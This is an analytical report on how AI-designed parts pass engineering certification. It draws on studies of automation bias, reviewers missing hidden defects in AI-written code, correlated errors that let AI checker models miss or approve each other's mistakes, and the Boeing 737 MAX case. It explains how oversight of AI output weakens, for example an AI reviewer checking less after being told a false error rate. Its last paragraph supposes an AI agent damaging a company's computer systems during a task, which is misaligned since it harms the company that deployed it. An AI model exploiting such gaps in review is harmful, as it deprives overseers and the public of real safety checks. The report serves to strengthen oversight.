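A useful sign is much more likely in one future than in another. An authority's approval of the first AI-designed part would be weak evidence, because it could happen under today's rules if engineers checked everything. A type approval that relied on an AI analysis no person had reviewed would be much stronger evidence, because the authority would have accepted automation of the check itself.

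Suppose such an approval is six times as likely when aviation approval is becoming faster as when it isn't. Seeing one then raises the odds of faster approval from 1:3 to 2:1, or from a probability of 25% to 67%. Even after such a dramatic event, the median date for new airliners moves only from 2039 to 2037, because the forecast still includes flight tests and the chance that AI won't be ready until 2035.

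Such an approval could be hard to spot, since manufacturers rarely publish their compliance evidence. Other signs are easier to follow.

| Sign | What to change |
|---|---|
| North Carolina's board drops the requirement that engineers be able to reproduce AI output | Lower the checking hours for sealed work there, but leave exempt manufacturers alone |
| An aviation authority accepts a qualified language model in place of a required software review | Lower the checking hours for flight software, but not for mechanical parts |
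| An authority accepts analysis without new strength tests for an unfamiliar kind of structure | Shorten the airliner delay |
| An authority publishes review times that fall after it adopts AI, while applications rise | Raise the chance of faster approval |
| Open cases grow faster than decisions | Lengthen the delay for that authority's products |
| Insurers add AI exclusions to most engineers' policies | Delay adoption by consultants, and by small firms in particular |
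| Investigators trace a fatal accident to an AI-designed part | Raise the chance of slower approval for similar parts |

One state board's decision should change a national forecast only slightly. If half a dozen boards made the same decision within a year, it would be reasonable to revise the forecast for the whole building group. The databank of state AI rules suggested by the NCEES committee would make these decisions much easier to track.

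The forecaster should also write down in advance what to conclude if no authority accepts unreviewed AI analysis, because that makes the result harder to explain away later. Suppose the chance of an authority doing so by 2032 is 60% if approval is becoming faster and 10% if it is not. If none has done so by then, the probability that approval is becoming faster falls from 25% to about 13%.

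## How to tell whether human sign-off is real oversight

Engineers can keep signing off on designs while checking them less and less, and authorities seldom set a minimum review time. An engineer who used to spend 40 hours checking a design could approve an AI-made one in ten minutes and leave much the same paperwork. Certification would then catch fewer mistakes, and it would slow AI less than predicted by a forecast that assumes each signature takes a fixed number of checking hours.

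### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. According to the research Tan summarises, the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and training alone does not prevent it.

People are also less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment that found this among 2,784 people reviewing an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. An engineer who doubts an AI-written stress report may face days of reanalysis, which is a much stronger reason to let it pass than the participants had.

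The bias is not universal. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online workers, who judged matters in which they had no stake or expertise. The effect of time pressure is unclear, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which it increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced that reliance.

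Some reviewers judge AI-written work too harshly. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. Participants tended to drop their first choice when they learned that an AI had written it, regardless of its technical merit. Rejecting good designs because of this bias is wasteful, but less dangerous than accepting bad ones.

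Reviewers' scrutiny may also fade as AI improves. In an experiment with 577 people, those who saw more AI errors used the AI less (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). If only one design in 50 is faulty, a reviewer could go months without seeing a reason to doubt the AI.

### Two experiments on checking AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct, on two it visibly failed an automatic check, and on two it passed the check despite a defect. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

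Participants missed the hidden defect in 43 of 71 cases, or 61%. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

Participants did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those 65 they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

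Experience helped, but even the seven advanced programmers fixed only 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

The 61% is a poor estimate of what an aerospace engineer would miss. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted trying less hard for that reason. The share of participants who fixed the defect also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The finding about confidence is more useful for judging a sign-off, because it suggests that a signer's confidence is weak evidence that the design is sound.

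In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at that point in a program. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident in both cases. Adding explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit. A fluent AI-written justification may therefore do little to help an engineer find a mistake in a compliance document.

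### How better drafts can let more faults escape

Suppose a company produces 100 designs a year without AI and 5% are faulty. Reviewers catch 90% of the faulty designs, so an average of 0.5 pass review. The company then uses AI to produce 1,000 designs a year, of which 2% are faulty. Hurried reviewers catch 60% of these 20, so 8 pass review. The designs submitted for review have improved, but the share that are faulty and pass has risen from 0.5% to 0.8%, and 16 times as many faulty designs reach users.

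| Designs | Faulty | Share of faulty designs caught | Faulty designs that escape | Escape rate per design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, without AI | 5% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1,000, with AI | 2% | 90% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1,000, with AI | 2% | 75% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1,000, with AI | 2% | 60% | 8 | 0.8% |
| 1,000, with AI | 2% | 21% | 16 | 1.6% |

These figures are invented, and 60% may be too high. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra hour finds the same share of the remaining faults. If reviewers needed 40 hours per design to catch 90% of faults, they would need about 16 hours to catch 60%. With ten times as many designs and no new staff, they would have four hours per design and catch only 21%, as in the last row.

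Lijo's model can also be used to distinguish a justified reduction in checking from overconfidence. A reviewer who knows how often the AI errs, and weighs checking time against the harm from an escaped fault, should check less as the AI improves. The escape rate then stays the same until the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. If the original 90% catch rate struck this balance, it should fall to 75% when the share of faulty designs falls to 2%, but it would fall to 60% if the reviewers wrongly believed that only 1.25% were faulty.

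*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once reviewers persistently get more designs than they can handle. A company could prevent this by limiting AI designs to the number its reviewers can check properly, but it would give up some of the speed-up. Human sign-off slows AI only if someone enforces such a limit.

### What an AI checker adds

A company could instead have a second AI model check the first, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens.

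One dataset contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. The two best models on the market may therefore be less independent than a customer expects.

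The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't mean that a second model would miss 60% of the first one's mistakes. People may also fall for some of the same wrong options as AI. Still, when Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, including leading models. The ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. If each new judge were equally correlated with the rest, no number of judges would provide more information than about five independent ones.

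AI checkers can still find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In a trial cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses. The papers and errors differed, so the comparison is rough. Litvak also did not count false alarms.

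Every system missed the same seven errors, and in each of them Litvak had deleted information. The engineering equivalent might be a stress report that leaves out a load. An AI checker could easily confirm every number in such a report without noticing the missing load.

An AI reviewer can also rely too much on a drafter's reported accuracy. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs containing nine financial figures. When Lijo understated the AI drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

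An AI review may not help the human signer either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

### The 737 MAX and delegated approval

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a sign-off can fail without any AI. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added a new flight-control software function, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. In both fatal crashes, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

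Boeing's authorised representatives, the employees who made approval findings, were supposed to act for the FAA while Boeing paid them. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that Boeing's approval organisation had 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 47, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

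The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents that recorded the test.

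In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their meeting notes that calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed.

Boeing then redesigned MCAS in March 2016 so that it could also act at lower speeds. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. FAA flight-test staff learned of the redesign, but key certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

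Boeing's own approval was also weak. The chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the 2012 test had gone badly. He told the committee that he had relied on his engineers' advice, so his approval added little further checking.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in its final audit, in 2021, that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The office also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give its representatives enough independence. An auditor who checked only that each required step had taken place could have missed these problems.

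In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to strengthen its oversight and gave it more ways to enforce the rules but did not end delegation. As of June 2026, the OIG still listed two of its 14 recommendations as open. One was to update the rule on changed products to address new technology added to older models, as MCAS was to the 737.

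A manufacturer can still influence certification work after the regulator takes it back. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilot reactions during the agency's review of whether to return the 737 MAX to service.

In July 2026 the FAA fully restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Boeing and FAA inspectors had been taking turns issuing the certificates, and that the FAA found their results comparable over eight months. An airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft, not its design. An aircraft could match the original MAX design and still have the MCAS flaw, so the FAA's decision is not evidence that delegated design approval now works.

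### Practical tests of a sign-off

Time per design is the easiest thing to check. An engineer who works 2,000 hours a year and signs 1,000 designs has at most two hours for each on average. If the firm says a proper review takes 40 hours, most of that engineer's reviews must fall short. A long review can still be a poor one, so an auditor should also ask what the signer tested and whether that test could have exposed a fault.

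The rejection rate is harder to interpret. In the invented example, reviewers rejected 4.5% of designs before AI. With AI, they would reject 1.8% if they still caught 90% of faulty designs, and 1.2% if they caught only 60%. The rate falls sharply in both cases because the designs are better. Careful and hurried review differ by only 6 rejections per 1,000 designs (18 versus 12), which could easily be chance. A reviewer who never rejects anything deserves a closer look, but an auditor needs other evidence to tell whether a low rejection rate comes from good designs or weak checking.

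A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by planting known faults in their ordinary work without warning. It should remove the faults before release. They should be plausible mistakes of the kind the firm's AI tool makes, including missing information. The test also needs enough faults to give a useful estimate. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

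Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed half of the hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one in eleven when one correct task had followed the failure. The second group had only six people, so the drop may not be typical.

A reviewer's independence depends on who prepared the evidence and who controls the reviewer's pay and promotion. EASA bars verification engineers from checking reports they helped write, which addresses only the first of these. If AI helps with the review, the firm should also record which model drafted the design and which one checked it.

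A signer also needs the power to stop a release. An auditor can ask for the last few refusals and find out whether the firm fixed the problem, overruled the signer or found someone else to sign. Anonymous surveys can also reveal pressure on signers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had these results about four months before the FAA approved the first 737 MAX.

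### Certification as ready-made AI oversight

Regulated industries already have much of what people want from AI oversight. Manufacturers keep records, named people accept responsibility, and companies must report certain failures. A government that wanted people to supervise AI-designed aircraft parts could build on these practices. Licensing boards can apply the responsible charge requirement to AI without a new law.

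The records are probably the most valuable part of sign-off. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, House investigators received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA and others, and could establish who knew about MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, and when. But the records did little to prevent the crashes, because the most important ones never reached the people who could have stopped the plane's approval.

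Making a named person responsible for sign-off is a weaker safeguard than it looks. On more than 80% of 737 MAX aircraft, the cockpit warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work. Boeing found the fault in 2017, and one of its authorised representatives agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. The FAA said it took no action against Boeing's representatives because they had followed their approved process, according to a letter from leaders of the House Transportation Committee.

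Incident reporting helps only if an authority acts on what it learns. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that MAX aircraft might crash 15 more times if Boeing did not fix MCAS, the Los Angeles Times reported. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed less than five months after the first.

Certification also examines the product, not the AI that designed it. Suppose an AI tool gives ten manufacturers the same wrong fatigue value for a printed alloy. Reviewers at each company see only their own plausible stress report, and nobody compares all ten. When a bracket breaks, the incident report identifies the part and its manufacturer but may not mention the tool. Authorities could require manufacturers to record the AI model and version used to design each safety-critical part and to include them in failure reports. Investigators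 could then check other parts designed with that model for the same mistake.

Such a rule would still miss work on things that need no outside approval, such as factory machines, test rigs and most consumer products. It would also do nothing about an AI agent that damages a company's computer systems while designing a safe bracket. A government that relied on certification to oversee AI would look most closely at the work engineers already check most, and would see little of the other engineering work that AI could take over first.
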